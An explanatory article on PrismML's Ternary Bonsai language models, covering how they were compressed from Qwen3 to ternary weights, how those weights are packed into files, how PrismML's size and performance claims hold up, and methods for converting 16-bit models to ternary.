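# Ternary Bonsai: PrismML's 1.58-bit language models

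## The release and the background to it

Ternary Bonsai is a family of three language models that PrismML, a company in Pasadena, California, released on 16 April 2026. Like the models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, they write text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. A language model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, which developers usually keep in a 16-bit format that allows tens of thousands of possible values for each number. In Ternary Bonsai, nearly all of these numbers are -1, 0 or +1, multiplied by a scale that each number shares with its neighbours. This makes the models small enough for a phone or an ordinary laptop, but somewhat less accurate. They are compressed versions of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

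The three models, named 8B, 4B and 1.7B, have about 8 billion, 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. PrismML (2026) states in its press release that they need about 1.75, 0.86 and 0.37 GB of memory, roughly a ninth of what 16-bit models of the same sizes need. The download for the 8B model is larger, at 2.18 GB, according to PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-8B-gguf*, the model card (the page of specifications that accompanies a published model). The models are free to download under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also allows commercial use and modification, but PrismML describes the technology behind them as proprietary.

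PrismML claimed in its press release that all three models "outperform most leading full-precision models within their respective parameter classes", where full precision means 16 bits. The company's own tables support this for the 8B model but not for the 4B model. The 8B model is ahead of three of the four 16-bit models in its table. In the table in PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-4B-gguf*, the 4B model is ahead of only two of its four rivals, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, and behind Qwen3 4B and Ministral3 3B.

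### Weights, tokens and memory

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training. To generate text, software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, 36 in the 8B model. Much of the work in each layer is multiplying the incoming numbers by weights and adding up the products. After the last layer, the model produces a score for each of the 151,936 tokens in Ternary Bonsai's vocabulary. The software picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Generating each token uses practically all the weights, so they have to be in the device's working memory for the model to run at a useful speed.

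The usual 16-bit format, FP16, stores each weight in two bytes. The 8B model has 8.19 billion weights, so it takes 16.38 GB of memory in FP16. The 4B model takes about 8 GB, and the 1.7B model takes 3.4 GB.

Quantisation rounds a model's weights so that they can be stored with fewer bits than in training. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, which a shared scale spreads over the range of the original weights. The fewer the values, the further each weight has to move to reach the nearest one, and the more the model's calculations drift from the original. Moderate rounding does little harm, but the damage grows quickly when very few values are left. According to PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai*, a blog post from March 2026, low-bit models have often lost too much ability in following instructions, reasoning over several steps and using tools to be reliable in serious products.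 Ternary weights are close to this low end, as each can take only three values before scaling (−1, 0 or +1).

People accept this damage because memory limits which models a phone can run. One app can't use all of a phone's memory. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, a post about a later and larger model, a model can use about 6 GB on a 12 GB iPhone. The KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far, has to fit into the same 6 GB, and it grows as the text gets longer. In their original 16-bit form, the 8B and 4B models are too big for this budget, and only the 1.7B model would fit. The ternary 8B model fits with almost 4 GB to spare.

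The comparison with 16-bit models overstates the practical saving a little, because people who run models on their own devices often use 4-bit versions already. At exactly 4 bits per weight, an 8B model takes 4.1 GB. Real 4-bit files tend to be bigger. PrismML gives 18 GB for a good 4-bit version of a 27B model, a third of its 16-bit size, and at that ratio an 8B model would take about 5.5 GB. Both sizes fit within the 6 GB limit, but the larger leaves hardly any room for the KV cache. For someone who already uses 4-bit models, going ternary therefore saves half the memory or a bit more, rather than the eight ninths saved relative to 16-bit. That can still matter a good deal. If an 8 GB phone makes the same share of its memory available to a model as the 12 GB iPhone does, the model gets about 4 GB, which is too little for a 4-bit 8B model but enough for the ternary one.

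### PrismML and its 1-bit models

PrismML grew out of research at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where its chief executive, Babak Hassibi, is a professor. PrismML's *About us* lists three other co-founders: Sahin Lale and Omead Pooladzandi, who head research together, and Reza Sadri, who is responsible for strategy. The venture capital firms Khosla Ventures and Cerberus Ventures backed the company, and Google and Caltech granted it computing time. Samsung became a supporter later. The early funding was $16.25 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Steven Rosenbush relayed in the Ben's Bites newsletter entry *PrismML, which says its 1-bit LLM achieves radical compression without sacrificing performance*. Part of this was seed money and part came through SAFEs, contracts under which investors pay now and receive shares in a later round. The total is small for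 an AI company, which may be one reason PrismML compresses other developers' models.

The company came out of stealth on 31 March 2026, about two weeks before releasing Ternary Bonsai, with a family of models called 1-bit Bonsai. These had the same three sizes and licence as Ternary Bonsai, but each weight could take only two values, -1 or +1, multiplied by a shared scale. The 8B version took up 1.15 GB. PrismML (2026) presented them as the first commercially viable 1-bit language models and quoted praise from four prominent people outside the company. Their praise is weak evidence about the models because all four have some tie to PrismML. Vinod Khosla and Amir Salek of Cerberus Ventures are investors, Bill Jia works for Google, which supplied computing time, and PrismML's website lists the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica as an adviser.

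In the same press release, Hassibi described 1-bit models "not as an endpoint, but as a starting point", and Ternary Bonsai was the next step. It gives up some compression to regain accuracy. By PrismML's account, the ternary 8B model scores 5 points higher on average than the 1-bit one and needs about 600 MB more memory. The 600 MB figure is based on the announced size of 1.75 GB. With the 2.18 GB file, the difference is about 1 GB.

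### Why add a zero

The gain comes from allowing weights to be 0 as well as -1 and +1. A zero weight leaves an input out of the sum. Without it, the model has to add or subtract every input, including those that had almost no effect in the original model.

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose a model multiplies the inputs 2, 1 and 3 by the weights 0.9, -0.8 and 0.04. The exact result is 1.8 - 0.8 + 0.12 = 1.12, and the third input contributes little because its weight is so small. Rounded to two values, the weights become +1, -1 and +1, and the best-fitting shared scale is 0.58, the average size of the original weights. The result is 0.58 × (2 - 1 + 3) = 2.32, about twice the correct answer, because the third input now counts as much as the others. With three values, the weights become +1, -1 and 0. The best-fitting scale is then 0.85, the average size of the two large weights,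 and the result is 0.85 × (2 - 1) = 0.85, which is much closer to the correct answer. The zero also improves the scale, since tiny weights no longer lower the average. A real model adds up thousands of such products and many of the errors cancel, so one example is little guide to the size of the effect in practice.

PrismML has offered both ternary and 1-bit models since. When it released a 27B model in July 2026, it recommended the ternary version for quality on laptops and the 1-bit version for phones, where memory is more limited.

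Ternary language models are older than PrismML. Ma, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, introduced BitNet b1.58 in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024). An earlier BitNet had used only -1 and +1. They added the zero for the reason just given, which they call "feature filtering". The number in the name is the information in a choice among three values, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits. They trained their models with ternary weights from scratch rather than converting finished 16-bit models. During training, their method divides the weights of a matrix by their average size and rounds each to the nearest of -1, 0 and +1. They trained ternary and 16-bit models of the same sizes on the same 100 billion tokens of text and compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At 700 million parameters the ternary model was worse, with a perplexity of 12.87 against 12.33. At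 3 billion it was slightly better, at 9.91 against 10.04, and its average score on seven sets of test questions was also slightly higher, at 50.2 against 49.7. The comparison was fair and the result striking, though the training was short and 3 billion parameters was the largest size at which they compared accuracy like for like. The drawback is that anyone who wants a ternary model this way has to pay for the whole of its training and cannot make use of the good 16-bit models that already exist.

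The term "1-bit" is sometimes applied to ternary models. Ma and colleagues call their ternary model a variant of "1-bit" models, and PrismML's April press release links to downloads of "1-bit Ternary Bonsai Models". PrismML's product names do distinguish the two, though. Each weight has two possible values in 1-bit Bonsai and three in Ternary Bonsai.

Another developer, deepgrove, had earlier published a ternary model also called Bonsai, which is unrelated to PrismML. It has only 500 million parameters. According to rustman-blog's *Bonsai*, it uses the architecture of Meta's Llama models, and deepgrove trained it on fewer than 5 billion tokens.

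### The Qwen3 base

Unlike Ma and colleagues, PrismML started from models that were already trained. Its model cards list Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B as the base models for the two larger versions, and *Ternary-Bonsai-1.7B-gguf* lists Qwen3-1.7B for the smallest.

| Model | Base model | Weights | Size at 16 bits | Size announced in April | Maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary Bonsai 8B | Qwen3-8B | 8.19 billion | 16.4 GB | 1.75 GB | 65,536 tokens |
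| Ternary Bonsai 4B | Qwen3-4B | 4.0 billion | 8.0 GB | 0.86 GB | 32,768 tokens |
| Ternary Bonsai 1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 1.72 billion | 3.4 GB | 0.37 GB | 32,768 tokens |

PrismML's April press release described the models as "built on a novel 1.58-bit weight architecture" and did not mention Qwen. Someone who read only that text could easily have concluded that a small company had designed and trained three competitive language models by itself.

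The phrase is hard to defend, even on a generous reading. A model's architecture usually means the arrangement of its layers and the operations in them, and the architecture listed on the model cards consists only of standard components that many other language models share. The models differ from ordinary ones in the format of their weights, and Ma and colleagues had described ternary weights two years before. PrismML did go further by making the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, ternary as well, whereas BitNet b1.58 kept them in full precision. The company can also fairly claim that its conversion is new, if it manages to turn a finished model ternary with little loss, but that is a claim about compression. PrismML describes its work as compression elsewhere. Hassibi spoke in March of the mathematical theory needed "to compress a neural network", and PrismML's *Introduction*,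 a page of its documentation, describes the Bonsai models as "quantized" to 1 bit or to ternary weights.

Most of Ternary Bonsai's knowledge and abilities come from Alibaba's training of Qwen3, and PrismML's contribution is how much of them it preserved in compression. The most informative comparison is therefore with Qwen3 at the same size. Comparisons with other companies' models reflect both the quality of the compression and the quality of the model PrismML chose to compress. On the 8B card, for instance, PrismML points out that its model ranks second among those compared; Qwen3 8B, its base, ranks first.

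PrismML has since been more open about its base models. It named Qwen3.6 27B as the base in the first sentence of its July announcement, and it named Qwen3.5 as the base of three smaller models released in October (PrismML, 2026). Those models belong to a second generation called Bonsai 2. PrismML's documentation now lists the three Ternary Bonsai models from April as superseded by Bonsai 2, although their weights can still be downloaded.

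## How ternary weights are stored and how many bits they take

PrismML gives two sizes for the ternary 8B model, 1.75 GB and 2.18 GB, both for the same 8.19 billion weights. The sizes differ because of packing, which is how the ternary values are arranged in bytes.

### One scale for 128 weights

Software rebuilds each weight from two stored numbers. PrismML gives the formula as

w = s × t

where t is -1, 0 or +1, and s is a scale in FP16. Each weight has its own t, but 128 neighbouring weights share the same s. Within a group, a weight can therefore only be -s, 0 or +s, while the next group may have a larger or smaller s. The 8B model has about 64 million such groups.

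BitNet b1.58, the earlier ternary model by Ma and colleagues, uses one scale for a whole matrix, which can contain millions of weights. PrismML's smaller groups need more storage for scales, but each scale can match the typical size of the weights in its group. This closer match probably matters more for PrismML's models than for BitNet, because PrismML starts from a finished model whose weights weren't trained to share a scale.

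PrismML published the 8B model in a layout called Q2_0 for llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models locally. Q2_0 gives each weight a 2-bit code q, where 0 stands for -1, 1 for 0 and 2 for +1. The program recovers the weight by computing w = (q - 1) × s, where s is a scale factor.

Suppose a group has the scale 0.03 and begins with the codes 2, 1, 0 and 2, which are 10, 01, 00 and 10 in binary. Subtracting 1 from each gives +1, 0, -1 and +1, so the weights are 0.03, 0, -0.03 and 0.03. If the model multiplies them by the inputs 4, 7, 1 and 2, the products add up to 0.12 + 0 - 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.15. Because the whole group shares one scale, the program can also add and subtract the inputs first and then multiply by the scale, which gives 0.03 × (4 - 1 + 2) = 0.15. A group of 128 weights then needs only additions, subtractions and one multiplication.

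Two bits allow four codes, and a ternary weight needs only three. The fourth, q = 3, would represent a weight of 2s. PrismML reserves it for future use, and the current models do not use it. This unused code accounts for most of the difference between the two published sizes.

### From 1.58 bits to a 2.18 GB file

PrismML advertises 1.58 bits per weight (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585), which covers only the ternary values. Each group of 128 weights also shares a 16-bit scale, which adds 16/128 = 0.125 bits per weight, for a total of 1.71 bits. *Ternary Bonsai 4B mlx 2bit*, PrismML's card for one of the smaller models, gives this total as the theoretical minimum.

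At 1.71 bits each, 8.19 billion weights take up 1.75 GB, the size given in the press release. The sizes PrismML announced for the 4B and 1.7B models, 0.86 GB and 0.37 GB, also match 1.71 bits per weight. So all three announced sizes are theoretical minimums, although the press release presents them as the memory the models need.

A file can come close to the minimum by packing five weights into each byte. Five ternary weights have 3⁵ = 243 possible arrangements, and a byte has 256 possible values, so they just fit. For example, the weights +1, 0, -1, +1 and +1 have the codes 2, 1, 0, 2 and 2. Read as base-3 digits, these make 2 × 81 + 1 × 27 + 0 × 9 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 197, which the file stores in one byte. To unpack it, a program can divide 197 by 81, which gives 2 and leaves 35, then divide 35 by 27, which gives 1 and leaves 8, and so on until it has all five codes.

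At five weights per byte, a group of 128 weights takes 26 bytes, or 1.625 bits per weight, because 25 bytes hold only 125 weights. The scale brings the total to 28 bytes, or 1.75 bits per weight. (The announced size is also 1.75, in gigabytes, but this is a coincidence.) The 8B model would take 1.79 GB in this form. No layout could do better if every group had to fill the same whole number of bytes, because 128 × 1.585 is 203 bits and 25 bytes hold only 200.

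Q2_0 is simpler and larger. It puts four weights in each byte, so a group takes 32 bytes for the codes and 2 for the scale. These 34 bytes work out at 2.125 bits per weight and 2.18 GB for the whole model, as on the model card. (The card also gives the size as 2.03 GiB, which is the same amount in larger units.)

| Layout | Bits per weight without scales | Bits per weight with scales | Size of an 8B model | Times smaller than FP16 |
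|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum for ternary | 1.585 | 1.71 | 1.75 GB | 9.4 |
| Five weights per byte | 1.625 | 1.75 | 1.79 GB | 9.1 |
| Q2_0, for llama.cpp | 2 | 2.125 | 2.18 GB | 7.5 |
| 2-bit format for MLX | 2 | 2.25 | 2.30 GB | 7.1 |
| 1-bit Bonsai, for llama.cpp | 1 | 1.125 | 1.15 GB | 14.2 |

The files PrismML published for the April models are 7.1 to 7.5 times smaller than FP16, short of the "roughly a 9× reduction in memory usage" it claimed. The claim would have been accurate for a file with five weights per byte. According to PrismML, the llama.cpp files are 1.07 GB for the 4B model and 0.46 GB for the 1.7B model, both about a quarter larger than announced.

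The largest ternary files are those for MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. PrismML's documentation page *Bonsai 8B* lists the MLX version at 2.30 GB. PrismML explains in *Bonsai 8B mlx 1bit* that MLX stores two 16-bit numbers for each group of weights, a scale and an offset that it adds to every weight. Bonsai doesn't need a separate offset, since it is always the negative of the scale, but the MLX format stores one anyway. This adds 0.125 bits per weight, bringing the total to 2.25 bits. The MLX card for the 4B model gives about 2.125 bits, but this must be a mistake, because the 1.13 GB file size on the same card corresponds to 2.25.

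For a while, MLX's 2-bit format was the only packed one. *Ternary-Bonsai-8B*, PrismML's page for a full-size 16-bit copy of the model, lists no other packed format as available but says more are coming soon. It also advertises a memory reduction of up to nine times.

The packing also explains why PrismML's figure of 600 MB for the extra memory over the 1-bit 8B model is too low. PrismML subtracted the 1-bit model's actual file size, 1.15 GB, from a theoretical size for the ternary model. The 1-bit figure matches a real file because one-bit values fill bytes without waste. The actual ternary file is 90% larger than the 1-bit file, rather than the 52% calculated from the announced figures. Packing five weights per byte would have made the difference 0.64 GB, close to PrismML's 600 MB.

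The developer compilade had already added such a layout, called TQ1_0, to llama.cpp in *ggml-quants : ternary packing for TriLMs and BitNet b1.58*, along with a 2-bit layout called TQ2_0. Compilade also found a way to extract the five values with multiplications, which most processors do much faster than divisions. TQ1_0 takes 1.6875 bits per weight, a little under 1.75, because it stores one scale for every 256 weights. This makes it a poor fit for Bonsai, which has a scale for every 128 weights, because TQ1_0 can't store different scales for two neighbouring groups.

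### How many of the weights are zero

The minimum of 1.585 bits assumes that -1, 0 and +1 are equally common. If one value is more common than the others, an encoder can give it a shorter code and save space overall.

In *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, Intel researchers Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) tested how much this could save in practice. They counted the zeros in 29 published ternary models from seven families. Zeros made up 29.7% to 51.5% of the weights, and more than a third in all but two models. In the models PrismML released in April, the share was 39.9% for the 1.7B model, 37.7% for the 4B and 38.3% for the 8B.

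They then designed a layout, BITCOS, that takes less space the more zeros there are. A bitmap stores one bit per weight, set to 1 if the weight is non-zero, and a separate list stores one sign bit for each non-zero weight. For example, the eight weights +1, 0, 0, -1, +1, 0, 0, -1 have the bitmap 10011001 and the signs plus, minus, plus, minus. That makes 8 + 4 = 12 bits, or 1.5 per weight, where a 2-bit format would need 16. In general, if z is the share of zeros, every weight takes one bit and a share of 1 - z takes a second, so the average is 2 - z bits per weight.

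BITCOS is smaller than a 2-bit format if any weights are zero. It is smaller than packing five weights per byte only if 2 - z, its bits per weight, is below 1.625, which requires more than 37.5% zeros. Twenty-six of the 29 models pass this threshold, but the April Bonsai models only just do. With scales included, the 8B model needs 1.743 bits per weight in BITCOS and 1.75 with five weights per byte, a saving of about 8 MB out of 1.79 GB. The saving is 5 MB for the 1.7B model and 1 MB for the 4B model. In the 27B model from July 2026, only 29.7% of the weights are zero, so BITCOS would make the file larger than packing five weights per byte.

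A better code would save little space. If 38.3% of the weights are zero and the rest divide evenly between -1 and +1, a code that treats each weight separately needs at least 1.577 bits per weight on average, only half a percent below 1.585. The saving is small because the weights in the April models are close to an even mix of the three values, so each stored value carries nearly as much information as a ternary value can.

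The even mix seems to come from PrismML's conversion method rather than from Qwen3. The 29 models include other ternary versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, made with a method called CAT-Q, in which 51.5% and 46.7% of the weights are zeros. BITCOS saves more on these versions. It stores the CAT-Q 8B model at 1.658 bits per weight including scales, or about 1.70 GB, which is less than the theoretical figure PrismML announced for its own 8B version.

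Replacing Ternary Bonsai's 2-bit codes would save much more space than choosing BITCOS over packing five weights per byte. The 8B model takes 2.18 GB in Q2_0, and would take 1.79 GB with five weights per byte or 1.78 GB with BITCOS. The main argument for BITCOS is speed, since its bits can be quicker to unpack on some processors.

### Which parts of the model are ternary

PrismML promoted the April models with the sentence "There are no higher-precision escape hatches." This refers to the common practice of leaving a compressed model's most sensitive parts at higher precision, which puts the average bits per weight well above the number in the model's name. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, the card for the first 27B model, says that a popular "2-bit" version of Qwen3.6 27B takes 2.8 bits per weight and a "4-bit" version takes 5.2.

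According to PrismML, four kinds of weights are ternary in the April models:

- the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers
- the attention matrices, with which each layer draws on earlier tokens
- the MLP matrices, with which each layer then processes every token separately
- the output layer, or LM head, which produces the scores for the next token

The embeddings and the output layer are the parts of the model most likely to be kept at higher precision, but the file size shows that PrismML didn't do this. In the 8B model, each has 4,096 weights per token for a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so together they have 1.24 billion weights, or 15% of the model. In FP16 they would take up 2.49 GB, more than the entire file.

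The embeddings and output layer of the 8B model are almost certainly ternary. PrismML's file is 2.18 GB, which is what the model's 8.19 billion weights take at 2.125 bits each, and storing those two parts at 4 bits would add almost 0.4 GB. The developer vinpix disagrees in *Bonsai-8B-llama.cpp*, and kept both parts at about 4 bits when converting the model to other formats, explaining that they were not ternary in the original. The resulting TQ2_0 file is 2.50 GB, even though TQ2_0 is slightly more compact than Q2_0.

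Only the normalisation weights, a tiny share of the total, stay at higher precision. The model uses them between its main steps to rescale the numbers passing through it so that they don't grow or shrink out of control. Vinpix counted 145 sets of these weights in the 8B model. Based on the model's dimensions, the sets contain about 308,000 weights in total, or roughly 4 in every 100,000, and take up 1.2 MB at 32 bits each. PrismML describes them on the 27B card as "a negligible tail".

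The group scales are a bigger exception. The 8B model has 64 million of them, which take up 128 MB at 16 bits each. PrismML discloses them and includes them in its 1.71-bit figure.

The claim also covers only the weights. The activations, the numbers the model computes from the text as it runs, are not ternary. Neither is the KV cache, which stores its numbers in FP16 by default, as PrismML notes for the newer models. This is one reason a running model takes up more memory than its file. In the later models that can read images, the part that processes images is not ternary either. Its weights are 4-bit in the first 27B model, and PrismML offers them at 8 or 16 bits for the second generation.

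The claim holds for the weights of the April models. PrismML's statement on the 27B card that Bonsai has "a bit-width that matches its name" is less well supported. A "1.58-bit" model in a file with 2.125 bits per weight exceeds its label by 34%, while a "2-bit" model with 2.8 bits per weight exceeds its label by 40%. The additional bits in the 2.8-bit model hold information that the model uses, so removing them would change its answers, but most of Bonsai's additional bits are empty space that a tighter layout can remove without changing any weights.

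### Repacking and the format of Bonsai 2

Repacking is harmless only if the software treats the weights as ternary. Vinpix found this problem with Q2_K, a common llama.cpp format that offers four evenly spaced levels for each group of weights. The standard conversion program chooses levels that suit smoothly distributed weights. Given weights of exactly -s, 0 and +s, it places the levels at -s, -s/3, +s/3 and +s. Because no level is zero, every zero weight becomes either -s/3 or +s/3.

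Vinpix reports that only 33% of the weights kept the correct sign. Something else may also have gone wrong, because about 62% of the 8B model's weights are not zero and, by this explanation, should have kept their sign. Vinpix fixed the problem by choosing the levels by hand so that three of them fall on -s, 0 and +s. The resulting file is 2.99 GB, but it runs on many graphics chips that don't support the ternary formats. In a text-prediction test it did as well as vinpix's TQ2_0 version, with a perplexity of 12.30 against 12.31. Vinpix didn't compare either file with PrismML's own.

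With Bonsai 2 in September 2026, PrismML moved to PTQ1_0, a layout that packs the ternary values more densely instead of giving each one a 2-bit slot. *Bonsai 2 27B* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives its size as 1.75 bits per weight, which matches packing five weights into each byte and storing one scale for every 128 weights. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* gives 1.76 bits per weight for the whole model. The extra 0.01 bits probably come from storing the normalisation weights and other small parts at higher precision.

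Denser packing saves about 1.3 GB at this size. The first 27B model had a theoretical size of 5.9 GB but took up about 7.2 GB. PrismML stated both sizes on the model's card, which it had not done in the April press release. PyTorchKR's *Ternary Bonsai 2 27B* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, gives 5.93 GB for the new file. llama.cpp already had TQ1_0, so the post goes too far in attributing the older file's size to the lack of any alternative to 2-bit slots. PrismML did lack fast software for a dense layout with Bonsai's smaller groups. The updated 27B model of November 2026 has the same 5.9 GB footprint, according to PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*.

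The downloadable PTQ1_0 file achieves the ninefold reduction that PrismML claims. Many people will still get a larger file, because PrismML's setup script downloads the PQ2_0 version of Bonsai 2 by default. PQ2_0 uses 2-bit slots, like the April files, and takes 7.2 GB for the 27B model. PrismML prefers it because it takes less work to unpack, so the model processes prompts faster, although PTQ1_0 generates text faster on some graphics cards.

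A third version uses the Q2_0 layout of standard llama.cpp. The April files used a different layout with the same name. Standard Q2_0 has one scale for every 64 weights, so for the first 27B model PrismML had to store each scale twice, which increased the file size to 7.59 GB. The two more compact versions of Bonsai 2 need PrismML's own build of llama.cpp. As of November 2026, the developers of standard llama.cpp were reviewing PTQ1_0 for inclusion.

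## How a 16-bit model is converted to ternary weights

PrismML has not published how it converted Qwen3 into Ternary Bonsai. Other groups have published methods for making ternary models, and their results show how difficult this is and how much training it can take.

### Rounding and its errors

The simplest conversion rounds every weight to the nearest of three values. The rule that Ma and colleagues use for BitNet b1.58 takes the average size of the weights as the scale. For n weights that share a scale, this is

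s = (|w₁| + |w₂| + ... + |wₙ|) / n

A weight becomes +s if it is above s/2, -s if it is below -s/2, and 0 otherwise. The table shows what this does to a made-up group of eight weights with an average size of 0.04.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.05 | -0.03 | 0.01 | -0.08 | 0.01 | 0.04 | -0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ternary value | +1 | -1 | 0 | -1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
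| Rounded weight | 0.04 | -0.04 | 0 | -0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Error | -0.01 | -0.01 | -0.01 | 0.04 | -0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | -0.05 |

The typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.024, which is 48% of the typical weight, 0.050. Most of the error comes from the two largest weights, which shrink to half their size or less.

Other rules do somewhat better. *CAT-Q* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 rule from image recognition. It sets weights to 0 if their size is below a cut-off of 0.7 times the average, and its scale is the average size of the weights that remain. In the example, this raises the scale to 0.058 and lowers the error to 39%. The best possible scale and cut-off for these eight weights would still leave an error of 38%. For a large group of weights that follow a bell curve, the minimum error is about 44%, so better rounding alone can't solve the problem.

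When a layer adds up thousands of products, many errors cancel out, but so do many of the correct products. If the inputs vary independently, the sum is therefore off by about the same proportion as the weights.

Each layer then passes its distorted results to the next, which adds more errors. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with seven weight matrices each. If every layer preserved 95% of the useful information it received, only 16% would be left at the end (0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.16). Real errors don't build up this regularly, but the calculation illustrates how a model can fail even when each layer loses only a little information.

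Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) report such a failure in *Scaling Post-Training Ternarization to Qwen3-8B*. They had a working low-bit version of Qwen3-8B saved as 16-bit numbers. To shrink the file, they tried to recover compact ternary values by fitting one simple set of levels to those numbers. The fitted weights were off by 50.5%, close to the error in the table, and the model's perplexity rose from about 13 to about 18,477. At that perplexity, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were guessing among 18,477 equally likely ones, so its text would be gibberish.

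Wang and colleagues tested fixed rounding formulas on Qwen3-4B. The model's average score on five multiple-choice tests fell from 68.25 to 40.16, compared with about 35 for guessing.

### Quantisation-aware training

Quantisation-aware training can recover much of this loss. The model makes its predictions with ternary weights, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting errors. But training normally improves a model through many tiny changes to its weights, and a weight that can only be -s, 0 or +s can't change by a tiny amount.

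Developers get around this by keeping a hidden copy of every weight at higher precision. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The software rounds each hidden weight w to a ternary weight ŵ.
2. The model reads some text and predicts the next tokens with the ternary weights.
3. The software calculates the loss L, which measures how wrong the predictions were, and the gradient ∂L/∂ŵ, which is how strongly the loss depends on each ternary weight.
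4. The software moves each hidden weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss.

The formula for the last step is

w ← w - η × ∂L/∂ŵ

where η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the change. At the end of training, the developers keep the ternary weights and can discard the hidden ones.

This formula is deliberately inexact. By the rules of calculus, the gradient for a hidden weight is

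∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂ŵ × ∂ŵ/∂w

The last factor is the rate at which the ternary weight changes as the hidden weight changes. Because of rounding, the ternary weight changes only when the hidden weight crosses a threshold, so this factor is almost always 0 and the exact formula would leave every hidden weight unchanged. The straight-through estimator replaces the factor with 1, as if there were no rounding.

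A hidden weight accumulates small updates until together they change the ternary weight. Suppose a group has a scale of 0.04, and therefore a cut-off of 0.02, and one of its hidden weights is 0.018. The ternary weight is 0. If each step raises the hidden weight by 0.001, the ternary weight stays at 0 for two steps and jumps to 0.04 on the third, when the hidden weight reaches 0.021. In practice the scale would shift a little too.

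Researchers have used such estimators since at least 2013. According to Wang and colleagues, the ternary language models BitNet, TriLM and Tequila all rely on the straight-through estimator. Mathematicians are still working out why such a crude approximation works. *Beyond Discreteness* (2025), for example, analyses how much data the estimator needs for one-bit weights.

Quantisation-aware training saves memory only when the finished model runs. During training, the hidden weights take as much space as those of an ordinary model.

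If a 16-bit version of the model already exists, it can also serve as a teacher. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Distillation instead trains the ternary model to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. A common choice of loss is

L = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the ternary model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the ternary model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.085. If the two models agree exactly, it is 0. Each position in the text provides more information this way, because the teacher's probabilities also indicate which other tokens would have been reasonable.

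### Training from scratch or from an existing model

The most expensive way to get a ternary model is to train it in ternary form from the start. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with a 2-billion-parameter model, described in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*. They trained it on 4 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as in their main 2024 comparison, and then on example instructions and conversations. They also published the hidden weights, which other developers can use for further training.

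The model averaged 54.19 over 16 tests. Of five 16-bit models of similar size, only Qwen2.5 1.5B scored higher, at 55.23, and the others scored between 42.05 and 48.70. Ternary training can therefore produce a competitive small model. The results don't show exactly how much ternary weights lower the score, because the other models were trained on different data, such as the 18 trillion tokens used for Qwen2.5.

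Ma and colleagues also compared their model with two larger models that other developers had converted to ternary weights. Their model averaged 60.68 on 11 tests, against 50.76 for a converted 7B Falcon3 and 49.75 for a converted 8B Llama 3. They took this as evidence for training from scratch. The results are good evidence that those two conversions were poor, but they don't show much about how good a conversion can be. Even the evidence about those two needs some caution, because the converted Falcon3 scored exactly 0 on one general-knowledge test, which may reflect a problem with the format of its answers.

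Quantisation-aware training can also start from a finished 16-bit model, which is a large advantage. Tequila, a method that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, needs 10 billion tokens to make a ternary version of a Llama 3 model, while BitNet b1.58 2B4T took 4 trillion. The 3B model made with Tequila averaged 57.60 on the five tests, compared with 54.16 for a BitNet model with 3.9 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens and 56.55 for a TriLM model of the same size trained on 300 billion.

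Several of the published models made with quantisation-aware training are small. Tequila's developers tested it only on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Georganas and colleagues examined five ternary models from ParetoQ, a study of low-bit quantisation-aware training. Those models have between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. But the method has also worked at the size of PrismML's 8B model. Wang and colleagues list TernaryLLM-8B, which was trained with both quantisation-aware training and distillation. Its training took 1 trillion tokens, 100 times as many as Tequila needs.

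### Conversion with little data

Post-training quantisation avoids the long training. Wang and colleagues developed CAT-Q, the method after which their paper is named, at Intel Labs China. It uses 512 passages of 2,048 tokens, about 1 million tokens in all, and doesn't retrain the original weights. Instead, it learns three numbers for each group of weights: a shift μ, a scale α and a cut-off Δ. It transforms each weight to

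x = (w - μ) / α

and compares x with the cut-off to choose -1, 0 or +1. The final weight is this value times α. The shift affects only the rounding, so the finished model doesn't have to store it.

CAT-Q runs the passages through the original and ternary versions of a few neighbouring layers, and adjusts the three numbers until the two versions' outputs are as similar as possible. Because it matches outputs rather than weights, a weight that has little influence on the output can end up far from its original value.

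For most of the process, CAT-Q also replaces the rounding staircase with a smooth curve, so that it can calculate useful gradients directly:

f(x) = [tanh(k(x - Δ)) + tanh(k(x + Δ))] / (2 tanh k)

The parameter k controls how sharp the steps are. With a cut-off of 0.5 and k = 1, the curve is nearly a straight line and turns 0.3 into 0.31 and 0.7 into 0.68. With k = 30, it turns them into 0 and 1. CAT-Q gradually raises k to 30 during the first 80% of the process and uses true rounding for the rest.

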